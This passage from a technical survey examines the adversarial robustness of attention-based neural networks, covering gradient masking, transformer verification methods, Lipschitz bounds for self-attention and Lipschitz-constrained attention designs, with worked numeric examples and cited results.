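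The networks also differed in ways other than attention. The self-attention network had 35% more parameters than the plain one and was the only one with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. Chance could also explain some of the result. If all three networks were equally likely to have the nearest adversarial example, a split at least as uneven as 20, 12 and 9 would occur about 9% of the time. Zhang considers 43 images too few for a statistical conclusion and recommends testing more images, datasets and kinds of attention. Because pointwise results depend so much on the input, Zhang also suggests studying attention models under global robustness.

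### One perturbation for many images

In these image experiments, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that alters the labels of many inputs:

$$P_{X \sim D}\big(f(X + \delta) \ne f(X)\big) \ge \kappa.$$

An attacker can prepare a single perturbation to use on many images before seeing them. If one perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the label of 30% of images, at most 70% of images are robust at $\varepsilon$. But every image could have its own harmful perturbation even if no single perturbation works on many of them.

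Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed for an image on one network also worked on the same image in a different network. Their results don't show how the networks compare under universal perturbations, where a single perturbation is applied to many images. A fair comparison would compute a universal perturbation separately for each network. One computed only for a ResNet might fail on a transformer because it doesn't transfer, which would make the transformer look more robust than it is.

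### Why attacks can overstate robustness

Most attacks follow the gradient of the network's scores. Gradient masking occurs when that gradient gives little or misleading information about a nearby decision boundary, so the attack fails and the network looks more robust than it is. The softmax in an attention layer can cause gradient masking.

Suppose a layer averages two values, 1 and −1, with attention weights $a$ and $1 - a$, and the sign of the average determines the label. If $g$ is the difference between the two inner products, then

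$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dg} = a(1 - a).$$

Now let $g = 200x$, where $x$ is the input. At $x = 0.1$, the first weight is almost exactly 1, and the output changes by only about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ per unit of $x$. Dividing the output by this slope, as in the earlier estimate of the safe radius, gives a distance of about 1.2 million. The true distance is 0.1, because the label changes at $x = 0$.

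An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would still move the input in the right direction in this example. But in a full network, the gradient sums effects along many paths, and larger effects from other paths can hide such a tiny one. The softmax at the end of a classifier can cause a similar problem, but an attacker can avoid it by using the raw scores. The softmax inside an attention layer is harder to avoid because later layers depend on its output.

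Curvature can hide a boundary even without a saturated softmax. In an attention layer, the queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so moving the input in a straight line can make the layer's output follow a curve. The gradient shows only the initial direction of that curve. Suppose the margin near an image is

$$M(x, y) = 1 - x - 100y^2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are changes to two input numbers. At the original image the gradient points entirely along $x$, where the boundary is 1 away. Along $y$ the boundary is only 0.1 away, but the slope in that direction starts at zero. After a small step of 0.01 along $y$, the slope there is already twice as steep as the slope along $x$. An attack that starts with a small random step can therefore find a boundary that an attack starting from the original image would miss.

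AutoAttack reduces these problems by combining attacks that use gradients with others that don't. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, switching from the 100-step gradient attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores of DeiT-S and the ResNet with GELU by 4.8 points each, and that of the ResNet with ReLU by 5.9. If the gradient attack had overstated the transformer's robustness in particular, the score of DeiT-S should have fallen more than those of the ResNets. This rough comparison is some evidence against gradient masking specific to attention in that experiment, although AutoAttack might have missed the same perturbations as the gradient attack.

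AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites attacks adapted to particular networks. The score of one CIFAR-10 network with an unusual design fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% under perturbations computed for a related network. Adapted attacks also lowered the CIFAR-10 scores of two convolutional networks with a modification called MeanSparse, by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The leading ImageNet transformer also uses MeanSparse, and its score of 62.1% was measured under AutoAttack, so an adapted attack might lower it too.

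## Attention models at single inputs: evidence from proofs

Researchers have so far proved robustness only for small or simplified attention models. For larger models, they have only bounded individual parts. Most verifiers were built for ReLU networks and rely on a structure that attention layers lack.

### Why attention is harder to bound

In a ReLU network, a verifier can split each ReLU into two linear cases, and the other steps only multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights and add the results. In an attention layer, perturbing the input can change both a query and a key, which the layer multiplies together. The layer also multiplies two uncertain quantities when it applies the attention weights to the values. No finite number of linear pieces can reproduce such a product exactly.

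A verifier also has to track how changing one token affects every other position. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that this takes a lot of time and memory.

Most transformers also normalise each token by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. The range of the result is very wide if the standard deviation can be small. For example, if the numerator lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result can be anything from 0.9 to 11.

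Bounding the variance one number at a time makes this worse, because separate bounds include the impossible case where a perturbation of fixed L2 length puts its full length into every number at once. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) calculates that for GPT-2 small, a language model that represents each token with 768 numbers, separate bounds overstate by a factor of 767 the part of the variance that grows with the square of the perturbation.

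### Enclosing a product

Suppose $x$ lies between 1 and 3 and $y$ lies between 2 and 4. Their product lies between 2 and 12, but that range alone loses track of how the product depends on $x$ and $y$. Linear bounds preserve some of this information. Since $x - 1$, $y - 2$ and $4 - y$ are never negative,

$$(x-1)(y-2) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; xy \ge 2x + y - 2, \qquad (x-1)(4-y) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; xy \le 4x + y - 4.$$

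At the midpoint, where $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the product is 6 and the bounds are 5 and 7.

The advantage appears when a later layer combines the product with one of its factors. Suppose the next step computes $xy - 3x$. Subtracting the range of $3x$, which is 3 to 9, from the range of $xy$ gives −7 to 9. Subtracting $3x$ from the linear bounds instead gives a lower bound of $-x + y - 2$, which is never below −3, and an upper bound of $x + y - 4$, which is never above 3. The exact range is also −3 to 3.

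The error at the midpoint is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so halving both intervals divides it by four. Errors also build up through the network, because the ranges for the second layer's queries and keys include the first layer's error, which loosens the bounds on the second layer's products.

Shi and colleagues used these bounds in the first verifier for transformers. For the softmax, they bounded the exponential and the reciprocal above and below by straight lines and treated the division as another product. They tested the method on sentiment classifiers, letting the vectors of chosen words move within a ball. The resulting bounds were much tighter than those from tracking ranges alone. The certified radius for each word also reflected how important that word was to the sentiment.

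Zonotopes, described earlier for pairs of runs, offer another way to enclose a product. With free numbers $e_1$ and $e_2$ between −1 and 1, the same example becomes

$$(2 + e_1)(3 + e_2) = 6 + 3e_1 + 2e_2 + e_1e_2,$$

and a new free number can replace the last term. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021. As Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, describe it, their method limits how many free numbers accumulate and uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1 to tighten the result.

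### Choosing between two planes

Every product also has a second linear upper bound. In the example, $3 - x$ and $y - 2$ are never negative, so their product isn't either, which gives $xy \le 2x + 3y - 6$. At $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, where $xy$ is 6, this second bound is exact and the bound of Shi and colleagues gives 10. At $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, where $xy$ is 4, their bound is exact and the second bound gives 8.

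Using the smaller of the two everywhere would be tighter, but the result would no longer be linear, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the network. In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, proposed a way around this. If $a$ and $b$ are the two bounds, then

$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(0,\, a - b).$$

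The last term is a ReLU, for which verifiers already have good linear bounds. Applying them gives the bound $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, a weighted average valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the bound of Shi and colleagues. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $3x + 2y - 5$, whose largest error is 2 instead of 4. One version of the method sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other adjusts them all by gradient-based optimisation to raise the provable margin.

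Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers trained on film or Yelp reviews. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight heads and a hidden size of 512, using layer normalization without the division by the standard deviation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers and 12 heads. Each classifier was tested on 140 tasks, in each of which the vector of one word could move within an L1 ball.

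With one layer, the proved radii were close to those from the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the rule proved radii up to 1.8 times as large and the optimisation up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The optimisation did worse than the older method on only one of the 1,400 tasks, but it averaged 16 minutes per task on the six-layer film-review model, compared with 11 seconds for the older method and 13 seconds for the rule.

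These radii are hard to interpret as protection against changed words because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors of meaningful words. Their optimisation also gave a smaller benefit in a different test, on a three-layer model at a fixed perturbation size. It raised the proved margin by 0.5% on average, compared with 1.2% for another group's tighter softmax bound and 1.6% for the two combined.

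Both methods analysed the same networks, so the gain of up to 3.6 times came from better proofs, not from greater robustness. The gains were larger for deeper models, so loose bounds probably understate the robustness of deep transformers most. Ranking deep transformers against other architectures by proved radius is therefore especially risky.

### Bounding a whole attention head

Ataei's November 2026 paper notes that earlier verifiers for transformers give no guarantee of how loose their bounds are, so a weak certificate could mean either a fragile model or a poor proof. To address this uncertainty, the paper studies one attention head at a time and how far a chosen linear combination of its outputs can move when its input tokens are perturbed.

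The main obstacle to finding the exact worst case is the multiplication of query and key, not the softmax. If the token that supplies the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently. If that token and another can both vary within boxes, the multiplication makes the problem NP-hard, even with only two tokens.

Robustness is easier to prove when words can be replaced only from a fixed list of candidates. With 20 tokens and five candidates for each, there are about $10^{14}$ possible sentences, but for a single head, one can fix the query to each of its five candidates in turn and solve each case exactly.

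For the hard case, Ataei bounds all the products together by putting them into one matrix. The method requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of pairwise products of a list of numbers is. This rules out many combinations that separate bounds would allow. The error then shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, so halving a small perturbation divides the error by about four.

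Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts and compared the results with those from CROWN, the linear-bound method that Shi and colleagues had adapted to transformers. The table shows how far each bound typically exceeded the largest output found, as a share of the range over which the output could move. Perturbation size is measured as a share of each token vector's length, and every token could vary.

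| Perturbation size | CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in every case tested, but it took a median of 22 seconds, compared with about 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. Neither column gives a safe radius, because a single head doesn't determine a label. Extending the method through many layers remains future work.

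### What current verifiers can handle

The annual verifier competition includes a benchmark with two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One network has two layers and the other has three. Each has three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. DeiT-S, the vision transformer in the earlier comparison with ResNet-50, has about 300 times as many parameters. The designers made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks classify 60% and 62% of unperturbed images correctly.

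The task is to prove robustness at 100 images for each network, with an L-infinity perturbation size of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The designers removed images where an attack succeeded or a basic linear-bound method could easily prove robustness, so a verifier's success rate on the remaining images does not estimate robust accuracy. The competition's overall totals of solved instances cover only its regular track. This benchmark is in the extended track, so the totals don't show how many of these 200 proofs succeeded.

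Other benchmarks in the competition that seem relevant provide little evidence about attention models' pointwise robustness. The regular track includes vision transformers inside image-generating networks, but these networks take only five numbers as input, and the property to prove concerns a predicted distance. A sentence-classification benchmark starts from vectors that a language model has already computed, so verifiers analyse only a small ReLU network.

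Sometimes a verifier fails because it can't process the model. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built attention networks that they could prove mathematically were robust. They limited how much the attention output could change and made the margin larger than the drop this change could cause. On 17 problems with softmax attention, three leading verifiers proved all 17 and two proved none. On 18 problems with a simpler form of attention without softmax, two verifiers proved all 18 and three proved none. The verifiers that proved none did not support the networks' operations.

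### An exact comparison

Liao and colleagues adapted the transformer to the solver to obtain exact safe radii, which allow a direct comparison of architectures. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which also gives weights that sum to 1 but is piecewise linear and can set a weight to exactly zero. For inner products of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. They also removed the division from the normalisation.

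The solver then minimises the L1 distance to an input with a different label, subject to constraints that encode the network's computation. Binary variables record the state of each ReLU and the order of the inner products, which sparsemax needs. Quadratic constraints represent the products exactly, without enclosing planes. If the solver finishes, it has found the nearest adversarial example within the search region or shown that there is none. Liao and colleagues sped up the search by tightening the range of each variable and examining small perturbations first. On five test inputs, these changes reduced the average time from 39 minutes to under 4.

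The task was to warn of lane departures on a motorway by predicting whether a car would leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all within the next second. Each input describes one second of driving in ten time steps, with 14 features such as speed, acceleration and time to collision. Liao and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer with a network of similar size that had a small feed-forward network in place of the attention layer. The transformer was more accurate, at 98.3% against 97.5%. Perturbations could change only the last time step, excluding its yes-or-no features.

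The first comparison covered 60 inputs that both networks classified correctly, searching up to an L1 distance of 0.03 around each. The transformer had the larger radius at 26 inputs, the plain network at 32, and they tied at two. If the two networks were equally likely to have the larger radius at each input, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Some transformer proofs hadn't finished after an hour and gave only a lower bound, but that bound always exceeded the plain network's radius, so the ranking at those inputs was still certain.

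The second comparison tested five transformers and five plain networks on 20 inputs each. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the plain networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. In the other 31 transformer cases, the nearest adversarial example was at an average distance of 0.0041. The 100 cases for each kind come from only five networks, so they are not independent, and Le and Cao's results show how much robustness can vary between training runs. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by some attack studies on images, that transformers are always more robust.

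Perturbing only the last time step may have favoured the plain networks. Both designs average the ten time steps before predicting a label. If the feed-forward replacement processes each step separately, as the transformer's other feed-forward parts do, a change to the last step affects only one of the ten values being averaged. In the transformer, attention can spread the same change to all ten. Perturbing every step would test whether the difference persists, but it would give the solver a much larger problem.

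## Attention over the whole input space: how steep it can get

The global guarantee that takes the least computation divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant, so the network must have one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its tokens can be arbitrarily large. The result holds in L2, L-infinity and related distances, and for any number of heads, as long as the learned matrices are not zero. Adding constant terms to the queries and keys doesn't change it.

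### Why the slope has no limit

Three tokens, each a single number, are enough to show the cause. Let the tokens be 0, $s$ and $-s$, and let the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token's inner product with every token is 0, so all three get a weight of 1/3 in its output. That output is their average, 0.

Now move the first token from 0 to a small number $t$. Its inner products become $t^2$, $ts$ and $-ts$, and its output becomes

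$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2} + s\,e^{ts} - s\,e^{-ts}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ts} + e^{-ts}}.$$

At $t = 0$, the slope of this function is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2s^2}{3},$$

which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. No finite number is large enough for every $s$.

The 1/3 is the direct effect of the first token, which makes up a third of the average. The growing term comes from the attention weights. As $t$ increases, weight moves from $-s$ to $s$, and the further apart those two tokens are, the more the average changes. For any scalar tokens and unit matrices, the derivative that Kim and colleagues calculate can be written as

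$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = a_{ii} + a_{ii}\,x_i(x_i - o_i) + \sum_j a_{ij}(x_j - o_i)^2,$$

where $o_i$ is the output for token $i$ and $a_{ij}$ are its attention weights. The last term is the variance of the tokens under those weights. In the example it is $(0 + s^2 + s^2)/3$, and the middle term is zero because $x_i = 0$.

The steep region is narrow. With $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output from 0 to about 57.5, and moving it to 0.05 raises the output to 99.3. Beyond 0.05, the output hardly changes, because an average of these tokens cannot exceed 100.

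A similar problem can arise in CBAM, which the theorem doesn't cover. If a layer multiplies a number $x$ by the weight $1/(1+e^{-y})$, where $y$ comes from other parts of the image, the product's slope with respect to $y$ is $x/4$ at $y = 0$. This slope is also unbounded, but it grows in proportion to $x$ rather than $x^2$.

### When the tokens are bounded

Real inputs are bounded, since pixels lie between 0 and 1 and text comes from a finite vocabulary. Attention is a smooth function, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded domain, but Kim and colleagues note that the constant then depends on the range of the inputs.

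Tokens inside a transformer are usually bounded too. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that transformers normalise tokens before each attention layer, which limits their length to some radius $R$ that depends on the learned parameters and not on the input. In the simplest case, normalisation gives every token vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. For GPT-2 small, with 768 entries, the length is 27.7. The variance of the tokens is at most $R^2$, so here it could be as large as 768.

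Normalisation can also create steep slopes, because it divides by a number that may be close to zero. For example, dividing a number by its absolute value turns 0.001 into 1 and −0.001 into −1. Software usually adds a small constant before dividing, which keeps the slope finite but can leave it very large. A bound for a whole transformer therefore has to include the normalisation layers as well as the attention layers.

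### How the constant grows with length and radius

Castin and colleagues bound the L2 Lipschitz constant of one attention head for all sequences of $n$ tokens with length at most $R$:

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

When the radius $R$ is large, doubling it roughly quadruples this bound, while doubling the number of tokens $n$ multiplies the bound by about 1.4. If $\|A\|$ and $\|W_V\|$ are both 1 and there are 196 tokens, the bound is 54 at $R = 1$ and about 4,850 at $R = 10$. The corresponding bound for a decoder, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, is about half as large when $R$ and $n$ are large.

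The growth with the square root of $n$ can occur. Suppose one token differs from all the others, and the others all give it nearly all their attention. Moving that token by one unit then moves $n - 1$ outputs by about one unit each, an L2 change of about $\sqrt{n-1}$. Castin and colleagues prove that such inputs give a constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, provided that $n$ is not too large compared with the token size. For BERT and GPT-2, this limit on $n$ is above $10^{80}$. By contrast, a sequence of identical tokens has a local Lipschitz constant of only 1 if $W_V$ is the identity matrix.

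A different bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens at all:

$$L \le \|W_V\|\,(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With both norms equal to 1, this bound is 30 at $R = 1$, which is better than 54, but it grows to about $10^{89}$ at $R = 10$. Castin and colleagues show that any bound covering every sequence length must grow exponentially in this way. The sequences that cause this growth are exponentially long, so the first bound is the relevant one in practice.

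### Using the attention weights

Neither bound takes account of how a particular input distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include this information. If $X$ is the matrix of tokens and $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, the local Lipschitz constant at $X$ is at most

$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \sigma(P_i)\right),$$

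where $\sigma(P_i)$ is the slope of the softmax that produces row $i$ of the weights. They also prove that this slope is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in the row.

This expression is largest, at 0.5, when two tokens share the attention equally. It falls to about 0.02 when one of them receives 99% of the attention, and to 0.005 when 196 tokens receive equal shares. For tokens of a given size, an attention head is therefore least sensitive when it concentrates on one token or spreads its attention widely.

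The example with tokens 0, 10 and −10 shows how much the bounds can differ. The table includes an earlier bound from SpecFormer, a training method by Hu and colleagues, as stated in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). It also includes a bound by Yudin and colleagues that tightens the one by Castin and colleagues.

| Quantity | Value | Where it applies |
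|---|---|---|
| Actual local constant | 67 | This input |
| Yudin and colleagues' bound | 134 | This input |
| Tighter version of Castin and colleagues' bound | 348 | All three-token inputs up to size 10 |
| Castin and colleagues' bound | 625 | All three-token inputs up to size 10 |
| SpecFormer bound | 4,800 | This input |

Yudin and colleagues' bound is the tightest at a single input because it uses the attention weights there, but a global guarantee has to cover every possible pattern of attention. Extending their bound to the whole domain therefore requires the worst-case softmax slope, 0.5, and the largest possible $X$. For 196 tokens with $R = 1$ and unit norms, this gives 210, while the tighter version of Castin and colleagues' bound gives 42.

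All these bounds apply to one attention head. Adding the bounds for the heads gives a bound for a layer, and multiplying the bounds for the layers gives a simple bound for a network. If each of 12 layers had a bound of 54, the product would be about $6 \times 10^{20}$, before including the feed-forward and normalisation layers. As with other networks, the true constant could be far smaller.

### How steep real attention layers are

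Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a passage 16 times as long had a constant about twice as large. On inputs built to make attention steep, it grew with the square root of the length, matching the theoretical worst case.

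For BERT, these artificial tokens were about as large as the real ones, so steepness near the worst-case rate doesn't require unusually large tokens. The randomly initialised GPT-2 needed token vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text. On real text, the trained GPT-2's constant sometimes grew even faster than the square root of passage length. Castin and colleagues attribute this to learned position information, which made token size depend on passage length.

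*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far the output can move from its value at a fixed input $X$ when the input changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A local Lipschitz constant is more demanding, because it also limits how much the output can change between any two perturbed inputs. Certifying the label of $X$ requires only a bound on the distance from the original output.

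Their method, LoFAST, separates the change into two parts. The first is the change that would occur if the attention weights stayed fixed, whose maximum it computes exactly. The second is the change caused by changes in the weights, which it bounds using the sizes of the matrices and the tokens. The table shows the results for one multi-head attention layer with its residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

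| L2 perturbation size | Largest change found by search | LoFAST bound | SpecFormer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0286 | 0.0291 | 16.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.1427 | 0.1462 | 90.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.2860 | 0.2943 | 197.0 |

At this input, the layer amplified small perturbations by a factor of just under 3. The LoFAST bound was at most 3% higher than the largest change found. The SpecFormer bound was about 600 to 700 times too high, which would make a moderately sensitive layer look extremely fragile.

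LoFAST might be improved further. It uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the softmax, but Yudin et al. and Luo et al. both show that the constant is 1/2. Using 1/2 would halve the part of the bound that comes from changing weights.

Even good bounds for single layers become loose when combined across a network. Havens and colleagues tried to certify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using small vision transformers. At an L2 perturbation size of 0.05, LoFAST certified 16.0% of images for a three-layer network, 11.9% for four layers and 8.3% for five. It took less than 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 20 seconds for a version of CROWN, the linear-bound method. CROWN certified more images at a perturbation size of 0.02 but failed on some of the larger perturbations because of numerical overflow. All these certificates are pointwise, and the LoFAST bound has to be recalculated for each input.

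Reducing the slope of attention during training improves robustness somewhat. Yudin and colleagues added a penalty on the softmax slope while fine-tuning a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. One setting raised accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% against a four-step gradient attack at 4/255, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% against AutoAttack at 2/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The penalty considerably reduced the network's typical local Lipschitz constant, but this reduction evidently wasn't enough to make the network robust.

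### Steep does not have to mean fragile

A model can be globally robust without having a finite Lipschitz constant. One example is a classifier with a single real input $x$, whose score is $x^3$ for class A and 0 for class B. The slope of the class A score is $3x^2$, which is unbounded, so that score has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The classifier's confidence exceeds 0.75 when $|x|^3$ exceeds $\ln 3$, or $|x|$ exceeds about 1.03. Its two confident regions are therefore about 2.06 apart. It satisfies the symmetric condition, which compares pairs of confidently classified inputs, for perturbation sizes up to about 2.06, and the asymmetric condition, where only one input has to be confidently classified, up to about 1.03.

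The score $x^3$ is steep only far from the decision boundary, where a large change in score doesn't change the label. The score $10x$ from the earlier example has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its confident regions are only 0.22 apart. These conditions depend on how quickly confidence can move from one class to another, while a Lipschitz constant also reflects steepness elsewhere.

Attention can be very steep at a classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier uses the first output from the three-token example as its score and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. For the tokens 0.01, 100 and −100, the score is about 57.5, so the classifier outputs A with a confidence of almost 1. Changing the first token to −0.01 changes the label to B, with the same confidence. If the tokens can be arbitrarily large, two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still get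 different labels with high confidence, so this classifier violates the symmetric condition at every perturbation size.

The theorem about attention doesn't determine which of these cases a trained transformer resembles. Normalisation limits the size of its tokens, and later layers may reduce or amplify a large change before it reaches the class scores.

The answer also depends on which global condition is used. The older condition of Katz and colleagues limits how much each score can change. Over an unbounded input space, the $x^3$ classifier and the three-token classifier both violate it at every perturbation size, however large the permitted change. But a score can satisfy this condition without having a Lipschitz constant. For example, $\sin(x^2)$ has unlimited slope but never changes by more than 2, so it satisfies the condition whenever the permitted change is larger than 2.

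Without a small global Lipschitz constant $L$, an attention model loses a simple proof of robustness. If $L$ is infinite, a certificate that divides the margin by $L$ gives a radius of zero. A finite constant may be no more useful. With $L = 54$ for the whole score vector, the earlier formula guarantees a gap of 0.12 between confident regions at a threshold of 0.99. With the 12-layer product of $6 \times 10^{20}$, the guaranteed gap is about $10^{-20}$. One can either redesign attention to have a small global constant or use a verifier that doesn't need one.

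### What a global verifier would need

No verifier from 2025 or 2026 is known to prove global robustness for softmax attention, although one may exist. TwoSafe, from Athavale and colleagues, supports piecewise-linear feed-forward networks, and its published version uses ReLUs. Fukuda and colleagues also restrict SABRE to feed-forward networks. Recent transformer verifiers prove pointwise robustness instead. For example, Liu and colleagues start from a given input and perturbation size, so their proofs cover one input at a time.

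TwoSafe avoids a classifier's final softmax by checking margins, but a verifier for attention would also have to bound the softmax inside each attention layer.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem, which is to find the largest possible weighted sum of the attention weights when a verifier knows only a range for each inner product. The paper proves that the maximum occurs when every inner product is at one end of its range. With 196 tokens, there are about $10^{59}$ such combinations, but only about 200 need checking once the tokens are sorted by their coefficients. The result is the tightest bound that these ranges alone can give. Using it substantially improved the proved bounds on small attention models that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

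Over the whole input space, however, ranges alone are of very little use. If two inner products can each be anything from −10 to 10, the weight on the first token can be anything from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to almost 1. Two copies of the network would both have this range, whether or not their attention weights were similar. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, tracking how the inner products depend on each other and on the values could tighten the bound further. A global verifier would also have to track how the two copies depend on each other.

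For a product of a query number $q$ and a key number $k$, it could use the identity

$$q'k' - qk = (q' - q)k' + q(k' - k),$$

where the primes mark the second copy. If all these numbers lie between −10 and 10 and differ by at most 0.1 between copies, the products differ by at most 2. Subtracting their separate ranges would allow a difference of 200. The softmax constant of 1/2 then limits how much the attention weights can differ, and the same identity applies when the layer multiplies those weights by the values. Normalisation would need its own bound on the difference between two divisions.

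These steps may still be too loose unless the input space is split into smaller regions. An inner product of vectors with 64 such entries could differ by up to $64 \times 2 / \sqrt{64} = 16$ between the copies. Halving this gives a bound of 8 on the change in the attention weights, which is useless because two sets of weights can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart in L2 distance. One could split the space by which token receives the most attention, because attention weights change slowly when one token dominates.

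The computation could be very large. A single head with 196 tokens has 38,416 inner products in each copy, while TwoSafe's largest network has 500 ReLUs. A global proof must also let the query and the other tokens vary together, which Ataei proved NP-hard for a single attention head.

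## Giving attention models a global bound

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because widely spread tokens can make the attention weights change arbitrarily fast. Designers can change how the layer compares tokens, keep the tokens and weight matrices small, or average the network's outputs over random noise. Some of these methods give a bound that covers every input, while others only tend to make the network less sensitive to changes in its input.

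### Comparing tokens by distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product of query and key with a negative squared distance:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\|q_i - k_j\|^2 / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(-\|q_i - k_m\|^2 / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad W_Q = W_K.$$

Because the query and key matrices are equal, each token is at distance zero from itself, so its weight on itself is at least as large as its weight on any other token. Tokens with distant keys receive exponentially small weights, which more than offsets the tokens' size. If the two matrices can differ, the layer may again have no finite Lipschitz constant.

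The earlier example with tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$ shows the effect. With squared distances and all matrices equal to 1, the slope of the first output as the first token moves away from 0 is

$$\frac{1 + 4s^2e^{-s^2}}{1 + 2e^{-s^2}}.$$

This never exceeds about 1.65, and at $s = 10$ it is almost exactly 1. Dot-product attention had a slope of 67 there.

The proved bound holds for tokens of any size, but it still depends on their number. For one head with $n$ tokens, and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound in L2 distance is

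$$L \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{d_k}}\,\big(4\varphi^{-1}(n-1) + 1\big), \qquad \varphi(x) = x e^{x+1}.$$

With 196 tokens and keys of length 64, this gives a bound of about 24 for one layer. Multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers gives about $3 \times 10^{16}$, even without the feed-forward layers. The new scores therefore make a global certificate possible, but a useful one also requires much smaller weights or a tighter way to combine the layers.

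### Cosine scores and centred normalisation

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes more of the network. According to Brau and colleagues, it replaces the inner product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between query and key but not on their lengths. It also scales down the output of each block before adding it to the block's input.

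Its normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers but doesn't divide by their standard deviation, the step that makes ordinary normalisation steep when the numbers are nearly equal. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of this normalisation by $D/(D-1)$ for tokens with $D$ numbers, which is barely above 1 when $D$ is large.

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, so, as with ordinary normalisation, its slope stays finite only if a small constant is added before the division. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets this constant to zero, which may make a global bound impossible. LipsFormer also leaves the weight matrices unconstrained during training. Its published results include ImageNet accuracy but, as Menon and colleagues point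 out, no estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant and no robust accuracy.

### Penalties on steep attention

SpecFormer, from 2024, keeps dot-product attention and adds a penalty on the largest singular values of its weight matrices. The method comes with a bound for a ball of radius $\delta$ around an input $X$, which Luo and colleagues state as

$$n(n+1)\,(\|X\| + \delta)^2\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\| + 1\big).$$

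Smaller matrices lower this bound, but it is only local because it grows with the square of both the number of tokens and the size of the input. The penalty also doesn't determine the bound's value in advance, because training balances the penalty against accuracy.

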